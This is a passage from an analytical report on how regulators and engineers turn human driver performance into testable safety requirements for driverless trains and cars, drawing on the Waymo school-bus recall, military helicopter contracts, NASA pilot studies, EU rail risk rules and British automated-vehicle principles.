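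Engineers cannot simply copy the missing details from existing codes of practice, one of the legal routes to approval, because these codes were written for trains with drivers. Europe's Rail found that the railway's existing safety barriers were also designed for manually driven trains, and had to reassess how well each would work under automation. Automatic train protection, for example, prevents a train from going too fast whether or not a person is driving. But the analysts needed more information about how a fully automated train would handle emergencies and communicate with passengers without a driver.

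### Stopping for school buses

A driverless car can behave unsafely when engineers encode two reasonable rules but get their priority wrong, as cases in the United States have shown. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Other states have similar laws. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta met a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which reports that the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

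Waymo explained the cause in a recall report to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software also had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. It sometimes concluded that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove off. A person who understands that the bus has stopped to let children cross would see no conflict between the two rules.

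The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. The problem began with a version dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions and made it more likely to classify its own vehicle as blocking someone. Engineers therefore need to repeat the school bus test whenever they change the prediction software, even if they have not changed the rule about school buses.

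Waymo corrected the order of priority. Its vehicles must now stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, even if this holds up another vehicle. Testers can check this by placing a Waymo vehicle where it appears to block the bus and confirming that it stays there until the lights go off and the arm folds back. Waymo installed the update in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

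The update did not end the violations. On 20 November, Austin's school district complained that it had recorded five more since Waymo announced the fix in a letter on 5 November, although some of those cars may not have received the update yet. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company considered the fix sufficient and refused the authorities' request to suspend its service in school districts. By late January 2026 the district had documented 23 violations, and Education Week (2026) reported that they had continued after the December recall.

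One of the later cases involved a different error. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, states that the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, but the corrected priority could not have helped once the car had accepted the wrong answer. If a person supplies an input to a rule, the requirement also has to include that person's error probability.

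Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall. An automated system that only matched human drivers would still break the law, so a requirement must specify whether the standard is the rule as written or the rule as people follow it.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

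Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but its value as evidence depends on how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and whether anyone would have recorded a violation. If the regulator wanted the cars to be as reliable at stopped school buses as British train drivers are at red signals, Waymo would need about 129,000 encounters without a violation to show this with 95% confidence.

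## Knowledge-based performance: why it resists specification

Knowledge-based performance, the reasoning operators need when no known rule fits, is the hardest part of their work to turn into a requirement. A regulator can count how often driverless cars meet a stopped school bus and how often they pass it, but nobody can compile similar counts for a train driver who sees smoke across the track and a stranger waving, because the next unfamiliar situation will probably involve neither.

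Taylor and MacLeod (1994), in *Quality Assurance and Risk Management*, concluded that knowledge-based performance is hard to specify when they considered which of Rasmussen's three levels of performance an authority could certify. They were advising the British Ministry of Defence on buying aircraft, including the Royal Navy's Merlin anti-submarine helicopter. Testers can measure skill-based performance fairly easily and predict when a crew will need it, so a contract can specify it and a trial can verify it. Taylor and MacLeod thought more or less the same was true of rule-based performance, although Waymo's trouble with stopping for school buses suggests that the difference can be large. Knowledge-based performance, such as planning, is novel by definition. Testers can at best mark a decision as correct or incorrect, and they cannot predict when the next one will arise.

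### The Merlin and Apache contracts

The plan for accepting the Merlin had two kinds of trial. Single task trials tested one piece of equipment at a time against pass/fail criteria that the two sides had agreed on. "Stressing mission" trials put a trained crew on a realistic flight with several systems working together. These had no pass mark, and the testers would declare the result afterwards.

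The prevailing view was that the contractor was not responsible for the competence of the navy's crews, so it could neither control nor predict their performance. People in the field joked that the crew was "Government Furnished Equipment". The navy therefore carried the risk. If a mission failed, the contractor could blame the crew, and the remedy would be more training rather than a better helicopter.

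That reason no longer applies when a machine makes the decisions, because the supplier then provides the decision maker too. But the supplier might still refuse to promise much. Taylor and MacLeod found it difficult to imagine a contractor guaranteeing that decisions made under uncertainty would be wrong less than 5% of the time.

The US Army put a limit on human error when it bought a new system for its Apache attack helicopters. The system sends target data between aircraft and ground units, and the Army wanted it to reduce the crew's workload. According to *Making MANPRINT Count in the Acquisition Process* (Metzler and Lewis, 1989), the specification required a 30% reduction in the time for each crew task, with a goal of 60%. The time for entering fire control data, for example, had to fall from 740.5 to 518.4 seconds. The Army also required 98% mission reliability, and human error could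 account for no more than 5% of aborted missions.

The 5% limit applies to aborted missions rather than wrong decisions, so it is not the guarantee that Taylor and MacLeod thought no contractor would give, although it looks similar. A crew that makes a wrong decision without aborting the mission, such as carrying on when it should turn back, does not count towards the 5%.

The limit also depends on how often the equipment fails. If 98% reliability means 20 aborted missions in 1,000, human error may cause one of them. Suppose that better components then reduce the other 19 to nine. Human error now causes one abort in ten, which breaks the limit although the crews perform exactly as before. (Taylor and MacLeod give the required reliability as 90%, which would allow 100 aborts, five of them from human error.)

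The task times were a stronger requirement because the Army gave bidders baseline times for 27 functions, and testers could time the same functions again with the new system. Most of these functions are practised sequences of steps, such as selecting a missile or sending a message, so the firmest numbers in the contract applied to skill-based and rule-based work.

Analysts on the Merlin project tried to include decisions too. They took human error probabilities for each part of a mission from published work or expert judgement, and experts estimated how each error would affect later decisions. A simulation then ran the mission many times to estimate its chance of success. The simulation can show which decisions matter most to the mission, but not how often crews get them wrong, because the analysts had to supply those probabilities at the start. Taylor and MacLeod called the findings indicative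 rather than definitive.

### Listing the situations

The argument against specifying knowledge-based performance has four premises. Engineers cannot list the situations in advance, they cannot count how often those situations arise, there is often no agreed right answer, and successes leave no record. Taylor and MacLeod's account supports the first two, and later work at NASA is relevant to the other two. If all four hold, nobody can calculate a human error probability, because the number of errors and the number of opportunities for error are both unknown.

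No list can include every situation that will require an operator to reason, because engineers can usually write a procedure for the situations they foresee, and what remains is whatever they did not foresee. But a situation that testers have planned can still be new to the operator. In the Norwegian simulator study, the researchers had planned every detail of accidents that took the crews by surprise. Testers can therefore keep a list of some situations that are new to whoever takes the test.

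An operator's thinking is also hard to list when it leads to no visible action. MacLeod and Taylor (1994), in *Does Human Cognition Allow Human Factors (HF) Certification of Advanced Aircrew Systems?*, give the examples of considering how the weather affects the radar and questioning a piece of evidence. The list of functions for the Merlin helicopter mostly followed the equipment already chosen, so it tended to leave out any thinking that matched no piece of equipment. MacLeod and Taylor regard such omissions as a source of "unspecified risk" in certification. They recommend questioning experienced crews of similar aircraft, preferably while the crews operate the aircraft or a simulator, but accept that no method can ensure that analysts examine every critical thought process.

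### Opportunities and right answers

Even a familiar piece of reasoning may be impossible to count. MacLeod and Taylor describe a pilot who calls the destination airfield to ask about the weather, perhaps because the sky looks different from the forecast or because another crew has just asked a nearby airfield the same question. On many flights there is no such clue, so the pilot does not call. A pilot who overlooks a clue does not call either, so an observer cannot distinguish a missed clue from a flight without one.

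The main obstacle is that a situation no rule fits is hard to identify, even afterwards, because whether a rule fits depends on what the operator knew at the time. One driver might have to reason about how to respond to smoke, while another might remember a fire last summer and respond the same way. The unpredictable timing is a smaller obstacle. Trees also fall at random, but a railway can estimate how many will fall on a line in a year because a fallen tree is easy to recognise.

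Testers can only mark a decision as correct or incorrect, but this is also less of a problem than Taylor and MacLeod suggest. The error rate for red signals comes from this kind of count. The difficulty is agreeing on which decisions are correct. In a NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) point out that rejecting a take-off is not always safer than continuing. Analysts often label an action as good or bad only after they know how the flight ended. By that standard, a train driver who stops in the smoke made the right decision only if the wind then changes.

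Testers can partly avoid this by repeating the situation and judging results instead of choices. The researchers in Norway counted whether crews completed the necessary action in time, regardless of their reasoning. A railway could similarly require that in at least 95 of 100 simulated emergencies, the train ends up where passengers can leave it safely. This works as long as everyone agrees on the goal. If the driver has to weigh the passengers' safety against that of a person beside the track, someone must first decide how much weight each deserves.

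### Successes that leave no record

Accident investigators may record an operator's faulty reasoning in detail, but when an operator reasons well, the journey is usually ordinary and nobody investigates it. Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions*, argues that studying only rare failures gives an unrepresentative sample of human performance. An engineer who uses that sample to decide what a machine must do will underestimate what people contribute.

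Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots and 12 air traffic controllers who had worked in control towers to find out what such a sample leaves out. Nine of the controllers said that at least once a week they made decisions that no procedure specified, and seven said they did so at least once a day. Ten said they improvised on standard procedures at least daily. All 12 had filed incident reports, but none had used them to describe what went right. They regarded adapting to routine disturbances as "what they get paid to do". The main US reporting system does little to encourage such descriptions, since it has 14 categories for the type of anomaly and only four for the controller's response.

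The controllers' answers are estimates from memory by a small group with an average of 33 years' experience. The researchers also gave them a presentation on resilient performance beforehand, which may have made them see more of it in their own work. A decision outside the written procedures is not necessarily knowledge-based, because controllers with this much experience have probably developed personal rules for many situations the procedures don't cover.

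Flight data cover far more cases, but they do not show why people acted as they did. An analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports found that only 12.4% fully followed the published arrival route, staying within 300 feet of the specified heights and within a mile of the specified path. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms, but the data do not show how many deviations were sensible adaptations and how many were poor flying or signs of an impractical route.

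Holbrook and colleagues also searched flight data for problems that pilots had corrected early. Using 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet during descent and 500 that were not, they trained software to recognise earlier conditions that tended to lead to excessive speed. They then searched the successful flights for cases where the danger appeared and went away. On one flight, the selected speed was unusually high until the pilot lowered it. On another, the pilot slowed the descent before the aircraft gained too much speed.

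This method could provide the missing count of opportunities, because every flight that enters a risky condition is a chance to correct it. But the software must be trained on examples of the bad outcome, so it works only for problems that airlines already know about. Its results also cannot show whether the pilot reasoned, followed a rule or acted out of habit.

In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the magazine of an airline pilots' union, NASA researchers estimate that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes. Between 2007 and 2016, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident. Pilots dealt with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, a figure that Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* traces to a joint report from 2013. This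 gives about 126,000 interventions per accident. Dividing by 0.8, the share of accidents often attributed to human error, gives about 157,000.

This comparison counts every intervention, including those where the crew only had to follow a checklist, but counts errors only if the flight ended in an accident. It does not show that 157,000 flights would have crashed without a pilot, or how often the pilots had to reason. The researchers call it a "thought exercise", and the union that published it campaigns against reducing the number of pilots in the cockpit.

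Even failures of reasoning are poorly documented. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examines 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots. Reporting rates varied with the type of failure behind the incident, and opportunities to learn were especially scarce when the cause was a poor decision. The number of reports therefore doesn't show how often pilots reason badly.

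Better data may become available. Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study*, published recordings of airline pilots in a simulator so that other researchers can try to measure how pilots adapt, though the analyses so far are preliminary. NASA's *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes using large language models to search existing safety reports for the same behaviour. People mostly file these reports after something has gone wrong, so the search is more likely to find recoveries than problems that a pilot prevented early.

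### Certifying an open-ended ability

Taylor and MacLeod recognised that the ideal design would be completely predictable and would never require knowledge-based performance, but that this ideal does not suit every job. A military crew has to guess an enemy's intentions and change its own plans, and being unpredictable may help it win. They suggested that, for such systems, an authority would want to certify the "limitless capacity for knowledge-based behavior".

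A limit on the number of wrong decisions would not show that a machine can handle unfamiliar situations. The machine could meet the limit by handling a few common situations perfectly and failing in all others. The authority would need evidence that good performance in one unfamiliar situation predicts good performance in another.

Authorities already accept human operators without numerical evidence of their knowledge-based performance. Taylor and MacLeod note that pilots qualified largely by flying on instruments and knowing the safety rules, while experienced instructors judged their "airmanship" subjectively. An instructor who has watched a student handle one surprise can assume something about how the student will handle the next, because people learn and fail in broadly familiar ways. An examiner has less reason to assume this about a machine, which may reason well about smoke on the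 track and still fail in a case that people find easy.

### Ways to specify behaviour in unfamiliar situations

One solution is to narrow the operational design domain until the system rarely encounters anything unfamiliar. Metros do this with platform doors and closed tracks. An open railway can cancel its driverless trains when fog is forecast, but it cannot stop smoke from drifting across the line while a train is moving. The train must then detect that it has left its domain, which means recognising conditions that its designers may not have described.

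*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) shows how difficult this is to prove. Zeller and Schnitzer, both at Siemens, took part in safe.trAIn, a German project that developed an example safety case for detecting obstacles in front of a driverless regional train. The project listed 22 properties of AI that could make the train unsafe and looked for evidence that each was under control. It found suitable methods for most, and the gaps were mainly in how the system handles rare or changing conditions.

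| Concern | What engineers need | Result in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | A way to find them, good performance on them, and reliable detection of scenarios absent from training | Not demonstrated |
| Artificial training data | Evidence that the gap between artificial and real data does not matter | Not demonstrated |
| Uncertainty | Evidence that it is low enough, and reliable monitoring during operation | Not addressed |
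| Changing conditions | A monitor that notices when the surroundings change or performance drops | Methods exist, but the project did not apply them |

Because of these gaps, the project could not prove that the detector performs well in rare cases, though it may. The gaps are significant because detecting an obstacle is much simpler than deciding what to do about smoke. Obstacles can also change during a train's lifetime, as people bring new things to level crossings. The project dismissed this concern, reasoning that people will not evolve in that time, but training data collected before electric scooters were common would include few of them.

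A second approach is to require a safe stop whenever the system's uncertainty is too high. This replaces open-ended reasoning with a rule that engineers can test. For example, they can present a train with an unfamiliar object and measure whether and how soon the train stops. But the rule works only if the system detects its own uncertainty. Stopping can also be the wrong decision, as it might be in a tunnel filling with smoke, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

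A stop also postpones the decision about when to continue. The Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin both stopped for the school bus and went wrong only when they moved off again. A requirement for a safe stop must therefore specify where the vehicle may stop, for how long, and who or what decides that it can move again. Many designs leave that decision to a person.

Testers can also measure performance on a sample of unfamiliar scenarios. They have to keep the scenarios secret, because a developer who knows them can train the machine until they are no longer unfamiliar. The result applies only to the kinds of situation that the testers sampled. Suppose a machine fails in 5% of the test scenarios, and these represent half of the unfamiliar situations it will meet in service. If nothing is known about the other half, the failure rate across all unfamiliar situations could be anywhere from 2.5%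 to 52.5%. More tests of the same kind would make the 5% more certain but would barely narrow this range.

Most of these tests would have to run in a simulator, because nobody can stage a car fire on a level crossing hundreds of times. Taylor and MacLeod held that certification is valid only for the real product in its real environment. The gap between artificial and real data in the German project strengthens their objection, because a machine may respond to simulation details that a person would ignore.

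Taylor and MacLeod proposed certifying performance as a probability. The authority would state how confident it was that the crew and aircraft together would meet the standard, and allow only a limited release into service, perhaps with extra supervision, monitoring and training. British military aircraft already entered service in stages, beginning with flights in temperate conditions. A railway could likewise begin with a few driverless trains on one line and extend their use as evidence accumulates.

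This approach openly accepts uncertainty, but it exposes the public to some risk while evidence is still being collected. An early period without accidents may also provide little evidence about situations that arise once in several years. If engineers update the software, evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one, as Waymo's change to its prediction software showed.

Monitoring should nevertheless work better for machines than for people. A train can record what its sensors detected and what it did on every journey, so its successes need not go unrecorded as a pilot's do. Engineers could search the records for moments when the system had low confidence and check how it responded. To find cases in which it detected nothing unusual and wrongly carried on, the railway would need a separate source, such as trackside cameras or people who review samples of the train's video.

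## Choosing the human standard: which person, and compared on what

After measuring how well people perform a task, someone still has to decide whether the machine must match the typical driver, an alert one or the best one. They also have to decide whether a machine that sees less well than a driver may make up for it by doing something else better.

### Three legal routes for a new train

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets the rules for this decision for significant changes to a railway. The company proposing the change, such as a train operator or a manufacturer, must identify the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable. It can show this in three ways and may use different ones for different hazards. An independent body assesses the work but may not tell the company which way to choose.

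The company can apply a code of practice, a written set of rules that is widely recognised in the railway industry and controls the hazard. It then does not have to analyse the risk further. Europe's Rail, for example, relied on the specifications of the ETCS train protection system to deal with trains that go too fast or travel further than they are permitted.

The company can also compare the new system with a reference system, which the regulation defines as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". It can then derive safety requirements from the reference system's safety analyses or accident records. Where the two systems differ, the company has to show that the new one is at least as safe.

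If neither of these covers a hazard, the company has to estimate the risk explicitly. It works out how often the hazard would cause an accident and how serious the accident would be, and compares the result with criteria in EU or national law. Under the regulation, minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. An estimate for watching the track could easily fail this test, since drivers noticed objects from much further away in a simulator than in field trials.

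### The case for the driver as a reference system

Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human train driver can be a reference system. They work at a research centre attached to Germany's Federal Railway Authority, but their paper does not give the authority's official position. If they are right, approval becomes simpler, because the designers of a computer vision system could show that it performs as well as a driver without estimating the risk of every kind of collision.

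A reference system must meet four conditions. The table applies them to a driver and to a driverless metro.

| Condition | Driver on the same line | Driverless metro |
|---|---|---|
| Has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval | Yes, as part of the whole railway | Yes |
| Has similar functions and interfaces | Arguable | Partly |
| Works in similar operating conditions | Yes | No, because the track is closed off |
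| Works in similar environmental conditions | Yes | Often not, because many metros run in tunnels |

Tagiew and Balaji's case depends on the word "similar" in the second condition. To establish similarity, engineers would list the driver's functions and match each one to a part of the technical system. Nobody plans to replace the driver with a humanoid robot, and Tagiew and Balaji see no need for a machine to reproduce all of a driver's mental skills. The outputs are easy to match, because both driver and machine use the horn and the brake. For the inputs, Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that a colour camera is similar to the human eye. A system that used radar instead would differ from the driver, so its designers would have to show in another way that it is at least as safe, which would still require knowing how well drivers perform.

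The conditions also restrict which measurements can be used. Tagiew and Balaji warn that results from other parts of the world may come from different operating and environmental conditions. The Russian and Japanese detection distances, for example, may not be a valid reference for a line in Germany.

The regulation's wording appears to allow a human reference. Its definition of a "technical system" excludes human operators, but a reference system only has to be a "system". The regulation uses that word for any part of the railway that undergoes a technical, operational or organisational change, and replacing a driver is such a change.

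The first condition is a bigger difficulty. The acceptable safety record is that of the whole railway, including its fences, its level crossings and the people who get out of the way when they hear a horn. Lahneche and colleagues estimate that drivers prevent only about 12% of collisions with obstacles. A machine that matched the drivers' detection would maintain the railway's record only if everything else stayed the same. Suppose drivers sound the horn when they see children playing near the line, but the machine sounds it only for objects on the rails. The machine could detect just as many obstacles and still hit more children.

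A person and an automated system can make different errors even when they receive similar inputs. A camera and an eye both receive light, but the software processing the camera's images may fail to detect an object that almost anyone would notice.

### Why a European analysis found no reference system

Europe's Rail found no suitable reference system for any of the hazards it studied in its December 2025 safety analysis, part of the R2DATO project. It judged the use and surroundings of driverless metros and people movers too different from those of a railway. It took ideas from their safety analyses without relying on them as references. Codes of practice covered a few hazards, and most of the others needed explicit risk estimation.

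This finding does not directly contradict Tagiew and Balaji, who focus mainly on detecting obstacles. Europe's Rail left perception to another team and analysed three other modules. One drives the train, one decides how to react to incidents, and one exchanges data with trackside equipment. A human driver is of little use as a reference for functions such as downloading route data.

The difference in scope does not fully explain the disagreement. The module that reacts to incidents is meant to take over the responsibilities of the driver and the train attendant, and one of its functions is called "Emulate action from driver". A driver would be an obvious reference for this module, but the analysis does not discuss using one. The team would have found few numbers to use anyway, because researchers have measured how quickly drivers notice an object far more often than how well they respond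 to an incident.

The German project ATO-RISK, which set out to derive criteria for acceptable risk on automated trains, started from a similar expectation. Its 2021 plan assumed that many hazards at GoA3 and GoA4 would need explicit risk estimation, because no codes of practice or reference systems existed for them. Metros could serve as a reference only in exceptional cases. The plan also required a check that the resulting requirements would not make trains less safe than they are with a driver on board, so human performance would still set a minimum even for requirements that engineers derived in another way.

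A driver is a plausible reference for camera-based obstacle detection because the driver and the camera perform similar functions and some measurements exist. For most other functions, explicit estimation seems unavoidable.

The EU is now reviewing the regulation. *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, 2026) describes a committee meeting on 24 June 2026 at which member states backed a mandate for the review. Their discussion of the regulation covered which changes count as significant and how companies transfer risks to one another, but not whether a driver can be a reference system. Britain has had its own version since it left the EU. The rail industry plans to review RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* once an updated version of the regulation is out.

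### Average, attentive, careful or best

The choice of person can change the requirement considerably. Suppose that one car driver in 20 is drunk, exhausted or distracted, and that these drivers crash ten times as often as attentive ones. If attentive drivers have one crash per million kilometres, the average for all drivers is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million kilometres.

An automated car with 1.2 crashes per million kilometres would crash 17% less often than the average driver but 20% more often than an attentive one. Replacing all human drivers with such cars would make the roads safer overall, but passengers who used to ride with an attentive driver would face a higher risk.

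Engineers may choose a human standard without noticing, because each way of measuring performance represents a different kind of driver. Accident records include tired and distracted people, so they reflect the average driver. The train drivers in the ATO-Sense simulators expected cubes to appear, so their results are closer to those of an attentive driver. The computer models in UN Regulation No. 157 represent an idealised driver.

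The best driver is hard to identify. British train drivers pass about one red signal in 43,000. Even if every driver were equally good, about 37% would pass none of their first 43,000 by luck alone. Combining the best result for each function, such as one driver's eyesight and another's reaction time, would describe a driver who does not exist.

Britain has chosen a standard for automated road vehicles that lies between the average driver and the best. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. According to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with these vehicles than without them.

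The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal benchmark for human driving. This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers without requiring exceptional skill, but it does not provide a crash rate. A court can consider what a careful driver would have done in one situation without knowing how often careful drivers crash. Accident statistics cannot easily supply that rate, because they do not record which of the drivers who avoided a crash were being careful.

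UN Regulation No. 157 uses almost the same words as the British standard, "competent and careful", but its driver models make its standard testable in certain motorway situations. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter about the British plans, describes the British standard as consistent with the UN Economic Commission for Europe's.

On 17 June 2026, the British government published ten draft principles that will help to decide whether a vehicle can be authorised for public roads (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the full set of rules is expected in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote. How to measure the standard has been a question from the start. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles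 for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government had asked for views on this the year before.

One draft principle requires vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads. This could conflict with holding them to the standard of a careful driver. A vehicle that waits behind a fallen branch to avoid crossing a solid line obeys the rule, but may create a hazard that a careful driver would have avoided.

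### One function at a time, or total harm

The Office of Rail and Road applies the human standard at two levels. Where a technical system takes over a function from a person, it should perform that function at least as safely. The automated railway as a whole must also achieve an outcome at least as good as that of a railway with human drivers and signallers. A system can pass either test and fail the other, as the invented figures below show.

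| Accidents in ten years | Drivers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with obstacles | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Accidents after a missed signal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Derailments from unreported track defects | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 13 |

System A is worse than drivers at detecting obstacles but causes fewer accidents in total. System B handles obstacles and signals as well as drivers do, and those were the only two functions its designers listed. It has had three derailments because drivers used to notice and report track defects, and nobody gave that task to the system.

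Comparing functions is practical before a system enters service, because engineers can test each function separately and see which ones need improvement. It also prevents a designer from using good performance at signals to excuse poor detection of people. But it requires a complete list of functions. Comparing total harm does not require such a list, and it includes the effects of functions on each other, though the system must first travel a very long way.

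Robotaxis are better suited to this comparison than driverless trains, since a large fleet can cover millions of kilometres. Suppose a fleet has 40 injury crashes in 50 million kilometres, and human drivers in the same city have two per million kilometres. Human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over that distance, so the fleet has 60% fewer. Allowing for chance in the fleet's 40 crashes, the reduction could plausibly be from 46% to 71%.

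The comparison is fair only if people and robotaxis drove in similar conditions. The next table shows how the result changes when the human figure is matched more closely to the fleet's driving.

| Human driving used for comparison | Injury crashes per million km | Crashes expected in 50 million km | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roads, all weather | 2 | 100 | 60% |
| City streets only, because the fleet avoids motorways | 3 | 150 | 73% |
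| Good weather only, because the fleet stops in heavy rain | 1.5 | 75 | 47% |

Correcting for the roads but not the weather would overstate the fleet's advantage, and correcting only for the weather would understate it. Differences in reporting can also distort the result, because a company may have to report every scratch, while people often settle small crashes privately. Counting only crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of records reduces this problem but leaves fewer to analyse.

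Blame also complicates crash counts. If a person drives into the back of a robotaxi, the person may be legally at fault even if the robotaxi braked for no reason. A comparison of total harm should include such crashes, but comparing driving skill requires investigating each one to find out whether the robotaxi's driving contributed.

Deaths are too rare to use for comparing a fleet that has driven 50 million kilometres with human drivers. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million kilometres, an equally dangerous fleet would have a 61% chance of causing none in 50 million. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than that of human drivers.

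The second aim of the British Act depends on the number of kilometres driven as well as the risk per kilometre. Suppose that people drive a billion kilometres a year and cause 100 injuries. Automated cars with 20% fewer injuries per kilometre would cause 80 over the same distance. But if cheap rides persuaded people to give up buses and trains, and car travel rose by 30%, the automated cars would cause 104 injuries, more than the human drivers did.

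A city may want to consider how automated vehicles affect traffic as well as how well they drive. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the vehicles interact with emergency services in its criteria for consenting to autonomous passenger services.

### Problems with matching a person

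Some people may not accept a machine that makes as many errors as a careful driver. Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend its service near schools after its cars passed stopped school buses, although human drivers passed them too. One reason to treat the two differently is that a software error may be present in every car of a fleet, whereas the police can punish one driver without affecting others. Another is that passengers and pedestrians have no control over the software, and a company profits from the risk they bear.

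A stricter standard can lead to more deaths if it delays a safer system. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year, that automated cars would kill 80 and that a regulator waits five years until they would kill only 50. If the cars would have improved just as quickly on the road, waiting leads to 20 more deaths a year, or 100 in total. If early approval would instead have removed the incentive to improve and left the cars at 80, waiting would prevent 30 deaths a year after the five years and make up for the initial loss in a little over three more. The right standard therefore depends partly on whether approval speeds up or slows down further improvement.

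An average can also hide a new kind of failure. Suppose human drivers fail to notice 10 of 1,000 pedestrians, with the same miss rate in every group, while a machine misses five. If all five are among the 20 wheelchair users in the sample, the machine has halved the overall miss rate but raised the rate for wheelchair users from 1% to 25%. A requirement needs separate limits for such groups, and testers need enough examples from each group to check those limits.

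The EU rail regulation could make such failures easier to overlook. It allows a company that uses a reference system to limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and identifying how the new system differs from it. When a camera replaces a driver, the most important differences may be in what the software fails to recognise, and a list of functions and interfaces would not reveal them. The company would have to test for unusual errors as well as compare the system's average performance with a driver's.

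Finally, human drivers may become safer over time, especially with aids such as automatic emergency braking. If their crash rate falls by 3% a year, it will be 22% lower after eight years. An automated car that had 20% fewer crashes than human drivers when it was approved, and did not improve, would then crash slightly more often than they do. The railway regulation partly deals with this problem by requiring that a reference system still qualify for approval, so a company cannot compare its train with an outdated one. For cars, Beyond the Vote reports that the British principles will also guide a yearly evaluation of each fleet's performance.

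The automated vehicle may also get worse with age or poor maintenance. If a technician mounts a camera at the wrong angle, it may no longer perform as it did in the approval tests. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports that the IMI, a professional body for the British motor industry, wants a compulsory standard of competence for technicians who work on driverless vehicles.

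The alternative to automation also changes when drivers get better technical aids. A camera that could replace a train driver could instead warn the driver about obstacles. If the driver and the camera detect different obstacles, they may avoid more collisions together than either would alone. A driverless train could then outperform today's unaided drivers and still be less safe than a train with a driver and the same camera.

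## From a human benchmark to a number for a technical function

After a company has chosen a human standard, engineers must turn it into a figure they can test a machine against. Two European projects have published such figures for driverless trains. The German project safe.trAIn allows an obstacle detector to miss 1% of obstacles. The safety analysis from Europe's Rail starts from a limit of one failure in a billion hours for any function whose failure could kill many people. The two limits differ enormously because the first counts misses per obstacle and the second counts failures per hour.

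### How "as good as driver" became 1%

The safety target for safe.trAIn's regional train was "overall as good as driver", according to Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*. The project used the driver as a reference system, one of the legal routes to approval. Because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, it chose a probability of failure on demand (PFD) over an hourly rate. It set the PFD at 1% and equated it with the detector's miss rate:

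PFD = 1 − recall

recall = obstacles detected / (obstacles detected + obstacles missed)

A detector that finds 297 of 300 obstacles has a recall of 0.99 and just meets the target.

Zeller bases the 1% on the ATO-RISK project "and further analysis", but does not show the calculation. ATO-RISK had estimated human error probabilities (HEPs) for an average train driver, as Braband, Kinas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Risk Analysis for Automatic Train Operation*. The project used two methods of human reliability analysis, RARA (the British railway version of HEART) and a method from Albrecht Hinzen's 1993 doctoral thesis, long the standard basis for such estimates on German railways. Hinzen gave an HEP for each combination of Rasmussen's three levels, the stress on the operator and the surrounding conditions. The table shows some of the values that ATO-RISK used.

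| Level | Good conditions, ideal stress | Good conditions, too much stress | Poor conditions, too much stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Rule-based | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

These values are half of Hinzen's. Hinzen deliberately set the probabilities high, so they would have been too lenient as a benchmark for a machine.

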